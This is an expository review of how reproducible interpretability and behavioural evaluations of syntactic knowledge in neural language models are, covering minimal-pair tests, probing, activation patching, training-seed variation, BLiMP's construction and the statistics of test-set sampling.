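# Reproducibility of Interpretability Evaluations of Syntactic Knowledge in Neural Language Models

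## What is measured, and what it means to reproduce it

A neural language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. The model learns grammatical behaviour this way, without anyone writing grammar rules into it. After "the keys", for example, a trained English model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Syntactic knowledge is the usual name for whatever in the model makes its predictions or internal states follow grammatical structure. Interpretability researchers test for this knowledge, try to locate it in the model, and try to work out which parts of the computation depend on it. Repeating a study with a second model trained the same way, or with new test sentences, can give a different number and sometimes a different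 conclusion.

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The lists it computes along the way are called its activations. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's, and a block of neurons, which works on each position separately. Pythia-410M, for example, has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. This research model appears often in the literature because its developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved throughout training.

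### Three kinds of evidence

In the sentence "The key to the cabinets is on the table," the verb is singular because English verbs agree in number with their subject, here "key". The plural noun "cabinets", right before the verb, is a distractor. It makes the example useful because a model that simply followed the nearest noun would choose "are".

Behavioural evaluation uses only the model's outputs. For example, a researcher gives the model "The key to the cabinets" and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The two versions form a minimal pair because they differ in one grammatically relevant respect. The researcher must also decide whether to compare the probabilities of particular words or of whole sentences. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) compares probabilities at the critical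 words, while BLiMP, a widely used benchmark of English minimal pairs, compares those of whole sentences.

A single comparison can also overrate a model that favours "is" everywhere. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, therefore count an item as correct only if the model assigns "is" a higher probability than "are" after the singular subject and a lower one after the plural subject. At steps 256 and 512 of 143,000 training steps, their models gave "is" the higher probability whatever the subject was. Such a model would have scored 50% if each prompt were scored alone, but no model reached 2% under the two-way rule. Yao and colleagues also measure the strength of a model's preference by its agreement gap, which is the log probability of "is" minus that of "are". The gap should be positive after "key" and negative after "keys".

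In probing, the researcher collects a model's internal activations at some layer for many sentences, labels each sentence singular or plural, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe does well on sentences it has not seen, the subject's number is recoverable from that layer. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), a recent example, starts from a corpus of about 1.58 million sentences with singular or plural verb labels. It reports probes and control probes at all 24 layers of Pythia-410M, with each layer's results averaged over three probe seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a procedure). It measures the model's behaviour separately, using BLiMP's agreement sentences. This separation is sensible because a successful probe shows that the information is present, but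 not that the model uses it.

Activation patching is an attempt to settle that. The researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinets" and stores the activation of one component, say an attention head. Then the model runs on "The key to the cabinets" with the stored activation written over the head's own, and the researcher watches whether probability moves from "is" towards "are". (The minimal pair now consists of two prompts that differ in their subject, where the behavioural test had two verbs after one prompt.) Yao and colleagues express the effect as a fraction, with G for the agreement gap:

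sufficiency = (G for "key" − G after patching) / (G for "key" − G for "keys")

Suppose the gap is +3 for the singular prompt and −3 for the plural one. If patching the head lowers the gap on the singular prompt from +3 to 0, the sufficiency is 3/6, or one half, because the patch moves the gap half as far as changing the word would. Their companion measure, necessity, is the share of the gap that disappears when the researcher replaces the component's activation with its average over many sentences. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour.

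### When the tests disagree

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another on the same sentence. For example, it might rank "is" above "are" after "The key to the cabinets", and a probe might decode "singular" from one of its layers without error, but patching the most promising attention head in that layer might not change the verb. In that case, the model's verb agrees with the subject and its activations encode the subject's number, but that head does not connect the two.

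Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, found something close to this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Earlier work had picked out four of its attention heads because, at a verb, they put their largest weight on the verb's subject much more often than word position alone would explain. Timkey and Linzen forced all four to attend only to the distractor. After "The woman by the window is", a model that treats the distractor, "window", as the subject should favour "dusty" over "amused". They scored the outcome on a scale where 1 means that the model behaves as if the true subject were the only noun, and 0 as if the distractor were. The intervention lowered the average from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly followed the subject. They also compared these heads with randomly chosen ones, and the result depended on the measure. The random heads had the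 larger effect on pairs of words like "amused" and "dusty" in 12.32% of bootstrap simulations, above the 5% threshold that Timkey and Linzen had set, but the figure fell to 3.46% when they measured the effect on the whole distribution over next words. The test covers one model and 48 sentences, so both results are fragile.

A probe can also succeed where the model's output fails. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) shows this with control verbs instead of agreement. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one who leaves, though Mary is the nearer noun. When a small Qwen3 model was asked questions about items of this type, it answered 25% correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing, while a probe identified the right person 90.3% of the time. The benchmark has only 48 items in three languages, and only half are of the "promise" type. The probe's score is also the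 best across all layers and several ways of combining activations, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge makes it optimistic. It is hard to explain a gap of 65 percentage points by these limitations alone, but its exact size means little.

Results can also change when a model is retrained with a different seed. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial agreement task with up to three distractors, using four training seeds. The four models performed almost identically, with 99.2% to 99.4% accuracy, and a probe for the subject's number reached at least 99%. But blocking the single attention link from the verb to its subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in only three of the models. The fourth evidently had another route. A researcher who had trained only the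 fourth model would have correctly concluded that it does not need the link, but that conclusion would not have applied to the other three.

### Reproduction, replication and robustness

Checking any of these results can mean reproducing it, replicating it, or testing its robustness to analysis choices. A reproduction repeats the analysis with the same data, code and model to see whether the result is the same. A replication tests the same question again with new data, a newly trained model or a new implementation. A robustness test is narrower, because it keeps the model and sentences the same and changes a part of the method that could reasonably have been different, such as the scoring rule or the type of probe. For the "key" sentence, running the published script on the published weights would be a reproduction, retraining the model with another seed before testing it would be a replication,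 and scoring the whole sentence instead of the verb would be a robustness test.

Different fields have used "reproduce" and "replicate" in opposite senses, which causes trouble for anyone reading across them. Barba's *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) traces "reproducible research" to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, whose group at Stanford wanted colleagues to be able to rebuild a paper's figures with a single command. By 2006 epidemiologists had added "replication" for an independent study with independent data. A 2009 machine-learning workshop paper then swapped the two words, with little justification that Barba could find, and others adopted the swapped version. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the computer scientists' professional society, in effect did the same when it began awarding badges to papers with checkable code. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology*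 (2020) exchanged the two definitions, so that another team now "reproduces" a result by using the author's own materials and "replicates" it by using independently developed ones.

Language research has not agreed on terminology either. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses "replicability" for a finding that holds across different datasets, while *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (2022) uses it for the exact repetition of reported evidence. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) describes some of the competing definitions as "diametrically opposed". The definitions conflict less than this suggests. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), a survey of such definitions, finds that almost all of them concern repeating the same or a similar experiment, with more or less variation in the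 conditions. To interpret a paper's claim that a result replicates, readers therefore need to know which conditions were held fixed.

*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) sets out a common scheme as a grid that sorts repeat studies by whether they use the same data and whether they use the same code. Interpretability fits the grid awkwardly because the model is the object under study, not data or code in the ordinary sense, and someone can train another. Belz and colleagues prefer the vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, in which reproducibility is the spread of values that come from measuring "the same or similar object" under different conditions. This definition usefully makes reproducibility a matter of degree, but it leaves unclear whether two models trained from different seeds count as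 similar objects. Sharma's four models suggest that the answer can depend on which test one applies.

### From training run to reported number

A figure such as "95% accuracy on agreement" results from a series of decisions and chance events, and each kind of variation enters at a particular step.

| Link | What is settled there | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | The starting weights and the order of the training text, which depend on the training seed | A retrained model may score differently, or reach the same score with different components |
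| Checkpoint | Which saved copy of the weights to test | An earlier or later copy may behave differently or use other attention heads |
| Test sentences | The nouns, verbs, distractors and sentence patterns, and how many pairs | Another draw of sentences moves the score; another pattern may test something else |
| Scoring or probing method | The comparison rule, the probe and its seed, or the settings of a circuit search | The same activations can yield different numbers |
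| Hardware | The processor and the software that do the arithmetic | Rounding differs slightly from machine to machine |

The links are not independent. A new training run changes the weights, so it can alter every later link. Hardware can affect the results during both training and testing.

The agreement study by Yao and colleagues shows several of these links. They tested ten versions of Pythia-410M that differ in training seed, and at step 2,000 their accuracy ranged from 88.5% to 100%. For the larger Pythia-1B they had a single training run, and accuracy varied by checkpoint, from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end. The later errors fell on sentences whose distractor had the opposite number from the subject, as in "key to the cabinets", so a test set with fewer such sentences would presumably have shown a smaller drop. Their test set held 192 pairs, so each pair is worth about half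 a percentage point. When they counted the neurons in a circuit, they took the smallest top-ranked group that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient, so the count depends on that threshold.

Reproductions in language technology often fail to match the original scores, even though they hold everything fixed except, usually, the hardware. Belz and colleagues gathered 549 pairs of scores, each an original and a rerun under conditions as close to the same as the second team could manage. In 36 cases the rerun produced no score, for instance because the code did not work. Of the remaining 513 reruns, only 77 (15%) matched the original exactly. (The paper's figure of 14.03% is the share of all 549.) Where the scores differed, the rerun was worse in 59% of cases. About three fifths of the differences were larger than 1%, and about a quarter were larger than 5%. Few of the scores came from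 interpretability studies, so the rates may not carry over to that field, but the causes probably do. Published papers often leave out some of what a rerun needs: the code and data, parameter settings, software versions, random seeds and hardware details.

### What the literature reports

It is hard to say how much of the research on syntax has passed any such check, but there is now a good account of what that research consists of. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) is a systematic review, which sets open rules for finding and selecting articles and counts the results. It started with 636 candidate articles, applied a cut-off date of 31 July 2025, and kept 337, from which it extracted 3,074 datapoints.

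Coverage is concentrated on English and on one family of models. Of the articles, 69% test only English and 91% include it. Google's BERT accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants. BERT fills in blanked-out words using the text on both sides, whereas the models that now dominate predict the next word. The concentration also makes consistent results across studies weaker evidence than they appear. Many studies presumably used the same few published sets of weights, and repeated tests of one set don't show what a second training run would have produced. The test material is similarly concentrated. Of the accuracy scores on agreement and related phenomena that Graichen and colleagues collected from outside the standard benchmarks, 77% come from one study.

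Most of the reported findings are positive. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% report recovering syntactic information from the model. Of the 140 mechanistic studies, which include patching and other work on a model's internal components, 79% report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Graichen and colleagues conclude that transformers encode a "non-trivial amount of syntactic knowledge", and the behavioural results give this conclusion some support. In the BLiMP scores they gathered, the median model scores above 85% in every agreement category, where guessing gives 50%.

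However, the 85% and 79% are based on what authors said about their own results, whether or not anyone repeated the studies. The reviewers acknowledge that publication bias, the tendency for positive findings to be published more often than negative ones, may have raised both figures. Probing studies also report success at much the same rate across all grammatical phenomena, even though models do clearly better on some than on others when researchers score their outputs. Graichen and colleagues take this as a further sign that a successful probe is a poor guide to what a model uses. Only 19% of the studies intervened on the model. The mechanistic papers used more than 80 specific methods, and when the reviewers divided the papers by method and phenomenon, the groups were too small and too mixed to compare.

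Gaps in reporting hinder reproduction even when everyone uses the same test. Of the 25 papers from which the review took BLiMP scores, 11 give results by grammatical category and the other 14 give only an average. Those 14 report no agreement score, so someone who reruns one of their models cannot check whether it handles "The key to the cabinets" as well as it did the first time.

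## Training the same model again

Repeated tests of a published model all examine the outcome of one training run. To find out whether a result holds for that type of model or only for that copy, researchers have to train the model again with the same design, data and settings but a different random seed.

### What the training seed decides

Training starts from random weights. The program takes a small batch of training examples and measures how badly the model predicts them, a quantity called the loss. It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch. The training seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs with different seeds make different adjustments and end with different weights.

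Different weights can still give the same behaviour. On sentences like those in the training data, runs tend to agree because a low loss requires similar answers from all of them. But if two rules fit every training example equally well, two runs can reach the same loss by following different rules, and the difference will show only on types of sentence missing from the training data.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained small networks to turn statements into questions, for example "the newts do see my yak" into "do the newts see my yak?" One rule that fits the training examples is to move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which depends on the sentence's structure. Another is to move whichever auxiliary comes first, which depends only on word order. The rules give different results for "the newts who don't fly do see my yak", where the correct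 question starts with "do" but the word-order rule produces one starting with "don't". The researchers left all questions of this type out of the training data and then tested the networks on them. They scored only the first word of the output because the networks often made unrelated mistakes later in the sentence.

They trained 100 copies of each network design, and the results for one design varied widely from copy to copy. That design was a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, with a form of attention that let it look back at earlier words. Its median accuracy was 1.00 on ordinary test sentences but 0.64 on the withheld questions, where copies trained on the same examples and differing only in their seed scored from 0.17 to 0.90. One copy mostly followed word order, while another mostly followed structure.

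Ambiguous training data doesn't always have this effect. The same study tested LSTMs, recurrent networks with an extra memory, and their median score was 0.05 or lower with every type of attention. At least half of the copies therefore followed the word-order rule almost every time. The design gave them a strong bias toward that rule, so the seed had less influence. That bias can depend on a small technical detail, though. When the researchers kept the LSTM's memory values within a fixed range, its median score with one type of attention rose from 0.05 to 0.43.

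### One hundred copies of BERT

The question experiment used an invented training set with a 75-word vocabulary, but *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) found that real text did not settle such ambiguities either. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT model, continuing each copy's training on a particular task. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

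The copies were trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, using examples from a large collection called MNLI. All 100 scored almost the same on MNLI's standard test, with accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the test examples. Of the 9,815 test examples, all 100 copies got 6,526 right and 526 wrong.

The researchers then tested the same copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect when models use shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model will get this wrong if it predicts that the second sentence follows whenever it reuses the words of the first. On these subject-object swaps, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the copy at 0% was applying the shortcut every time. The best copy was modestly above chance, so none of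 the 100 reliably distinguished subject from object in this task.

The copies' accuracy varied most where the shortcut and the grammar conflict. HANS has six main categories, and the copies were reasonably consistent on five of them. On the sixth, where the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Accuracy often barely varied when the shortcut gave the right answer. For example, "The tourists by the actor called the authors" implies "The tourists called the authors", and every copy scored at least 98% on items of this kind. McCoy and colleagues think the likely cause is that training can stop at many equally good points and the model has too few built-in biases to favour one of them. This fits the results of the question experiment.

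These results are a problem for comparisons that train each model design only once. On subject-object swaps, two training runs of the same design could have differed by more than 60 points, and the standard test would not have revealed the gap.

### An early reversal over agreement

An earlier reversal in research on agreement shows how little one model's failure can prove. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) asked whether LSTMs can learn subject-verb agreement from ordinary text. A network trained directly to predict whether the upcoming verb would be singular or plural made errors in fewer than 1% of cases. A network trained only to predict the next word did much worse, especially when a distractor stood between the subject and the verb. The researchers concluded that next-word prediction was not enough and that models would need more direct training on grammar.

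Two years later, Gulordava and colleagues (2018) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained LSTMs only on next-word prediction, in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, and found that the networks predicted agreement reliably over long distances. Their tests included grammatical but nonsensical sentences, in which the meaning of the words does not help predict the verb's form.

An easier test is therefore unlikely to explain the better results. The training is a more likely explanation, because the later networks were much larger and the researchers had tuned their settings more thoroughly. The later work changed the model and not the seed, but it exposed a similar mistake, since the 2016 study tested particular trained networks and drew a conclusion about what next-word prediction can teach any network. A success would have been more informative, because a single trained network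 that handles agreement shows that the training method can produce one.

### Repeating pretraining

Pretraining a language model costs far more than fine-tuning one, so few groups can do it even ten times. Two public collections of pretrained models help with this. The MultiBERTs are BERT models pretrained from different seeds, released with the multi-bootstrap, a statistical method that accounts for variation in both seeds and test items. The PolyPythias are Pythia models pretrained from different seeds, with ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and checkpoints throughout training.

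Van der Wal and colleagues, who released the PolyPythias in 2025, found that training was mostly very similar across seeds, but they also identified some outlier runs. Outliers matter a good deal in small samples. One outlier among five runs is part of four of the ten pairwise comparisons.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five PolyPythia runs at each size to measure how similar the models' predictions are. They compared all the probabilities that two runs, p and q, assign to the next word w, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

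KL(p, q) = sum over all words w of p(w) × log( p(w) / q(w) )

The divergence is zero when the two runs make identical predictions, and it grows as they differ. It measures something different from agreement in test scores. Suppose that after "The key to the cabinets" one run gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and "are" 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is about 0.23, but both runs give "is" the higher probability and pass the test. If the probabilities are instead 0.51 and 0.49 in one run and 0.49 and 0.51 in the other, the divergence is less than 0.001, but only the first run passes.

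The similarity between runs rose, fell and then rose again during training. Up to about step 16, every run gave roughly equal probability to all words. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs became much more alike because each was learning how common different words are, without yet using the context. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they became less alike as each began to use context differently. After that they slowly became more similar, faster in the larger models. The smallest models finished training about as different from each other as they had been at the start. The loss fell throughout, so the runs were still getting better at predicting text while they were becoming less alike.

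This timing may partly explain why agreement accuracy varied so much among the ten runs of Pythia-410M that Yao and colleagues tested at step 2,000. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the sharp divergence ended at about that step, so the runs might well have been closer in accuracy later in training.

Comparing the runs' preferences on BLiMP's sentence pairs showed the same broad pattern. The MultiBERTs also seem to follow it, but they have no saved checkpoints between the start and step 20,000, so the first two phases can't be observed.

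Runs ended up much closer together on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of" than on rare words and content words such as nouns. On rare words, they finished further apart than they had started. This suggests that an agreement test with common verbs like "is" and "are" should give more repeatable results than one with rare verbs. However, the measurements cover general text, not agreement specifically, and they come from a small sample of English and models that are tiny by current standards.

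### Two studies from 2026

*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba et al., September 2026) reports one result that held when the seed changed and another that did not. The paper concerns pre-pretraining, a short warm-up on artificial sequences before a model sees any ordinary text. A typical warm-up task uses several kinds of brackets that overlap and must all be closed. In 2025, a group led by Michael Hu reported that such a warm-up improves a model's grammar, and suggested that the brackets teach the model something general about sentence structure.

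Yamaguchi and colleagues tested larger models on much more text. They had the resources for only one run in most settings, but for a model with 3 billion weights they trained three pairs from different seeds. Each pair had one model with the warm-up and one without. The table gives the effect of the warm-up in each pair, averaged over six checkpoints from the second half of training. General ability is the average score on ten benchmarks of reading, science questions, common sense and word prediction.

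| Effect of the warm-up, in percentage points | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| BLiMP, all categories | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| BLiMP, subject-verb agreement | −0.1 | −1.5 | +2.8 |
| BLiMP, quantifiers | −8.7 | +3.9 | −0.3 |
| BLiMP, ellipsis | −2.3 | −1.9 | −1.3 |

The gain in general ability is almost the same in all three pairs, but the effect on BLiMP changes sign between pairs, and the effect on subject-verb agreement varies more. A team that had trained only the second pair could have reported that the warm-up harms agreement, while a team that had trained only the third could have reported a clear benefit.

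The category scores also suggest that the warm-up may help with some constructions and hurt others, with the effects cancelling in the overall BLiMP score. The effect has the same sign for all three seeds in eight of the twelve categories, positive in four and negative in four. If the signs were random, we would expect all three seeds to agree in about three categories. This is weak evidence, because the category scores all come from the same six models.

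BLiMP results also changed from one checkpoint to the next within a single run. In six of the twelve combinations of model size and training text, the effect at the last checkpoint had the opposite sign from the six-checkpoint average. This never happened for general ability. In one combination, the effect was a gain of 2.9 points at the last checkpoint but a loss of 0.3 points on average. In a longer run, one warmed-up model's BLiMP score fell from 79.5% to 64.4% between 84 and 100 billion words or word pieces of training text, while its general ability score rose from 56.8% to 59.1%.

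Much of this instability comes from parts of BLiMP that do not test syntax. The effect of the warm-up had an average standard deviation across checkpoints of 5.7 points in the semantic categories, which cover quantifiers and words like "ever". The figure was 1.5 points for word forms, a group that includes subject-verb agreement, and 0.9 for syntax in the narrow sense. Researchers interested in syntax would therefore do better to look at these last two groups than at the total.

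In *From Parallels to Divergence* (October 2026), Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld created 96 artificial languages by combining different word orders, case endings and other grammatical rules. They were particularly interested in action nominals, phrases like "John's destruction of the city" that express an event as a noun. For each language, they trained three models the size of GPT-2 small from scratch, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They tested each model on 34 grammatical phenomena, with 100 minimal pairs for each, and found an average accuracy of 88.4%.

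The three runs must have agreed almost perfectly on some of these phenomena. One test checks the order of subject and verb in simple sentences. In 93 of the 96 languages, the average over the three runs was 100%, so every run scored 100%. The lowest average was 99.3%, or two errors in 300 answers, so the runs for that language differed by at most two points.

We can infer much less about the seeds from other averages. One test covers the rule that the subject of a simple sentence takes no case ending, and in one language the average score was 51.7%. Three runs could produce that average by each scoring about 52%, or by scoring 5%, 50% and 100%. In this group of languages, a subject with the wrong ending looks like the subject of a different, legitimate kind of sentence. The models may therefore have had two plausible analyses available, and the question-forming networks disagreed most in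 that situation.

### Why some results survive a new seed

The size of each effect relative to the ordinary differences between runs explains much of the contrast in Yamaguchi's study. Without the warm-up, general ability varied by 0.5 points across the three seeds, and the warm-up added about 1.8. BLiMP scores varied by 1.6 points, and the warm-up added about 0.2. If the differences are normally distributed, the 95% confidence intervals from the three pairs of models are roughly +1.5 to +2.1 points for the effect on general ability and −1.3 to +1.8 for the effect on BLiMP.

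The BLiMP interval includes zero, but it also includes an effect as large as the gain in general ability. The warm-up's effect on the overall score is therefore too small to detect with three pairs of models, which doesn't show that the warm-up leaves grammar unchanged. Yamaguchi and colleagues' wider set of results provides a better argument against the grammar explanation, because general ability improved much more consistently than BLiMP scores did across model sizes and training texts.

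The same reasoning applies to the artificial languages. One type of action nominal keeps the case endings of a full sentence. In languages with this type, models scored 84.0% on the action-nominal tests if subordinate clauses had a special verb form, and 73.7% if they did not. Each figure is an average over 36 runs, so random seeds are unlikely to explain the ten-point gap. In one group of languages with English-like word order, models scored 92.2% with one subordinate-clause system and 91.2% with another, averaged over 24 runs each. Averaging removes some of the noise, but a one-point difference still calls for more caution.

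Ambiguity in the training data also matters, and I expect it to produce the largest differences between runs. The ranges of 0.17 to 0.90 and 0.0% to 66.2% both come from tests on which a shortcut that worked in training gives the wrong answer. When the training data and the test point to the same answer, accuracy is often close to 100%, which leaves little room for runs to differ. A high score from one run is therefore more likely to be repeated in other runs than a middling one, provided the test sentences resemble the training data.

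The evidence on model size is more direct, because Fehlauer and colleagues compared five sizes of the same model on the same text. Runs of the larger models made more similar predictions. But their largest model had 410 million weights, and Yamaguchi's models, with 3 billion, still gave opposite signs for a small effect. Larger models may vary less between runs, but still too much to reliably measure differences of a point or less.

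It is harder to say whether fine-tuning is less stable than pretraining. The largest variation on ordinary English comes from 100 fine-tuned models that all started from the same pretrained weights, so sharing those weights does not guarantee the same behaviour. However, that study's training set allowed shortcuts that its test penalised, while the pretraining studies mostly used tests closer to what the models had learned. A fair comparison would put the same ambiguity into both kinds of training and use the same test for both. Without one, the difference between the studies could come from the data as easily as from the stage of training.

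## Test sentences and scoring rules

The same fixed model can get different scores on two tests because of a change in the test sentences or in the rule that turns probabilities into right and wrong answers. BLiMP is a good example of both effects because many studies use it.

### How BLiMP is built

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) divides English grammar into 67 paradigms, each covering one contrast with 1,000 minimal pairs. The paradigms are grouped into 12 categories, and six paradigms fall under subject-verb agreement. A linguist wrote a template for each paradigm, and a script filled its slots from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items labeled with their grammatical features. One template yields "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and its ungrammatical partner "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model gets a pair right if it gives the whole grammatical sentence a higher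 probability than the whole ungrammatical one.

Twenty crowd workers judged five pairs from each paradigm, or 335 of the 67,000 generated pairs. Their majority vote matched the intended answer on 96.4% of these pairs, and individual workers matched it 88.6% of the time. A paradigm passed if the majority vote matched the intended answer on at least four of its five pairs, and two candidates failed. This check would miss many moderate faults. Even if the workers spotted every bad pair, a template with one bad pair in ten would pass about 92% of the time.

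### Many sentences, few structures

A template can produce a thousand sentences with nearly the same structure. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, point out that the verb directly follows its subject in four of BLiMP's six agreement paradigms. The other two contain a distractor, but the subject is always the first noun. A model could therefore succeed on the whole category by matching the verb to the first noun, without representing the sentence's structure.

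To test how well such shortcuts work, they wrote a simple rule for every paradigm, such as checking for a certain word or looking at a fixed position. The rules averaged 84.35% and got every item right in 14 paradigms. GPT-2, the best model in the original BLiMP paper, scored 81.5% in that paper's main table. The comparison favors the rules, because the rule writers had seen the paradigms, while GPT-2 had not been trained on them. The rules' results show that a high score is possible without knowledge of structure, but not that GPT-2 got its score that way.

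Warstadt and colleagues had run their own check with a model that predicts each word from the four before it. It scored 61.2% overall, and they concluded that local word patterns probably can't solve BLiMP. But Vázquez Martínez and colleagues note that this average hides a large difference within agreement. The simple model was only slightly behind the neural models when the verb directly followed its subject, but far below chance when a distractor came between them. Only the distractor paradigms distinguish the two kinds of model, and they make up a third of the agreement score. GPT-2 scored 22 points lower on pairs with a distractor than on pairs without one, so its overall agreement score of 89.0% depends heavily on the easy paradigms.

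The templates also produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that both members of a pair are equally odd, so the grammatical contrast must explain any difference in probability. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues doubt that the oddness cancels out, since it could interact with the grammar. They cite evidence that implausible meanings affect people's judgements even when people choose between two sentences.

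As an alternative, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues used the LI-Adger dataset, which covers 519 sentence types from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook. Linguists wrote eight plausible sentences of each type by hand, and large groups of people rated them. The team arranged the sentences into 2,391 minimal pairs and tested several masked models, including BabyBERTa, a small model trained on speech to children. All of them fell further short of human accuracy than models do on BLiMP. A trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two, did about as well as BabyBERTa. But the dataset is smaller than BLiMP and has no labels for grammatical phenomena, so the results cannot show whether models did worse on agreement in particular.

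The eight versions of each sentence type also let researchers measure how much a judgement depends on word choice. After putting all ratings on a common scale, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues found that ratings within a set of eight varied by 0.288 standard deviations for humans and by 0.451 to 0.554 for the neural models. Choosing different words should therefore change a model's results more than a person's.

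### Which verbs to test

Agreement tests usually try only a few verbs in each sentence. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, assembled a list of 3,562. They kept those whose singular and plural forms are both single entries in a model's vocabulary, which left between 980 and 1,265 verbs, depending on the model. For each sentence opening they then calculated two scores:

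equally weighted score = share of verbs for which P(correct form) > P(wrong form)

model-weighted score = sum of P(correct form) / sum of [P(correct form) + P(wrong form)]

Both sums run over all the verbs. The equally weighted score measures whether a model can conjugate any verb it is given. The model-weighted score measures how often the model would produce a correct form if the verb were sampled from its own probabilities.

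Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model prefers "are" to "is" but prefers "exists" to "exist". It scores 100% on a test that uses only the verb "be", but its equally weighted score over both verbs is 50%. If "are" and "exist" together receive 70% of the probability the model gives to these four forms, its model-weighted score is 70%.

The table shows what happened when Newman and colleagues applied this to BLiMP's agreement sentences.

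| Model | BLiMP's own verbs | Long list, equally weighted | Long list, model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (cased) | 90% | 73% | 81% |
| BERT (uncased) | 85% | 69% | 78% |
| RoBERTa | 78% | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-2 | 91% | 75% | 82% |

Accuracy fell by 12 to 17 percentage points when every verb on the list counted equally. On sentences from an older dataset, the size of the drop depended on the construction. GPT-2's accuracy fell from 96% to 76% when a prepositional phrase separated the subject and verb, while the cased BERT's fell only from 91% to 88% when an object relative clause separated them.

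Part of GPT-2's loss may come from ambiguity rather than a failure of grammar. After "The officer", the word "experience" looks like a plural verb with a singular subject, but it could also be a noun, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming". GPT-2 uses only the preceding words, so it can't rule out the noun. BERT and RoBERTa also use the words that follow, but they lost a similar amount.

The models did worst on verbs to which they assigned low probability. For object relative clauses, the cased BERT scored above 94% on verbs in the top 90% of its probability distribution and below 80% on verbs in the bottom 0.001%. Testing only a few verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. For "The senators that the skater ___ are young", the older dataset included "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT got "like" wrong. It correctly conjugated "meet", "encounter", "see" and "face", the verbs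 to which it assigned the highest probability. Whether a model that fails only on unlikely verbs knows the agreement rule depends on whether knowing the rule means applying it to every verb.

### How much a new draw of sentences matters

The 1,000 pairs in a BLiMP paradigm are a sample of the many pairs its template could produce. Warstadt and colleagues assume that 1,000 is enough to limit random noise. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is

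standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

At 80% accuracy on 1,000 pairs this is 1.3 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 points each way.

But pairs from one template share words, and a model that mishandles a verb will tend to fail on many pairs that contain it. Assume, for illustration, that the pairs come in groups of 50 that share a key word, and that the correlation between results within a group is 0.1. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1, or 5.9, so the 1,000 pairs give about as much precision as 169 independent ones. The standard error rises to 3.1 points and the interval widens to about 6 points each way.

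The verb effects that Newman and colleagues found make some correlation of this kind likely, but we can't infer its size in BLiMP from them. If it exists, adding key words would reduce the standard error much faster than generating more sentences from the same words. With 10,000 pairs spread over the same 20 key words, the standard error in this example would fall only from 3.1 to 2.9 points.

A comparison between two models is more precise when both are tested on the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 82% on the same 1,000 independent pairs, and they disagree on 100 of them. The standard error of the two-point difference is 1.0 point, compared with 1.8 if each model were tested on a separate set of 1,000 pairs.

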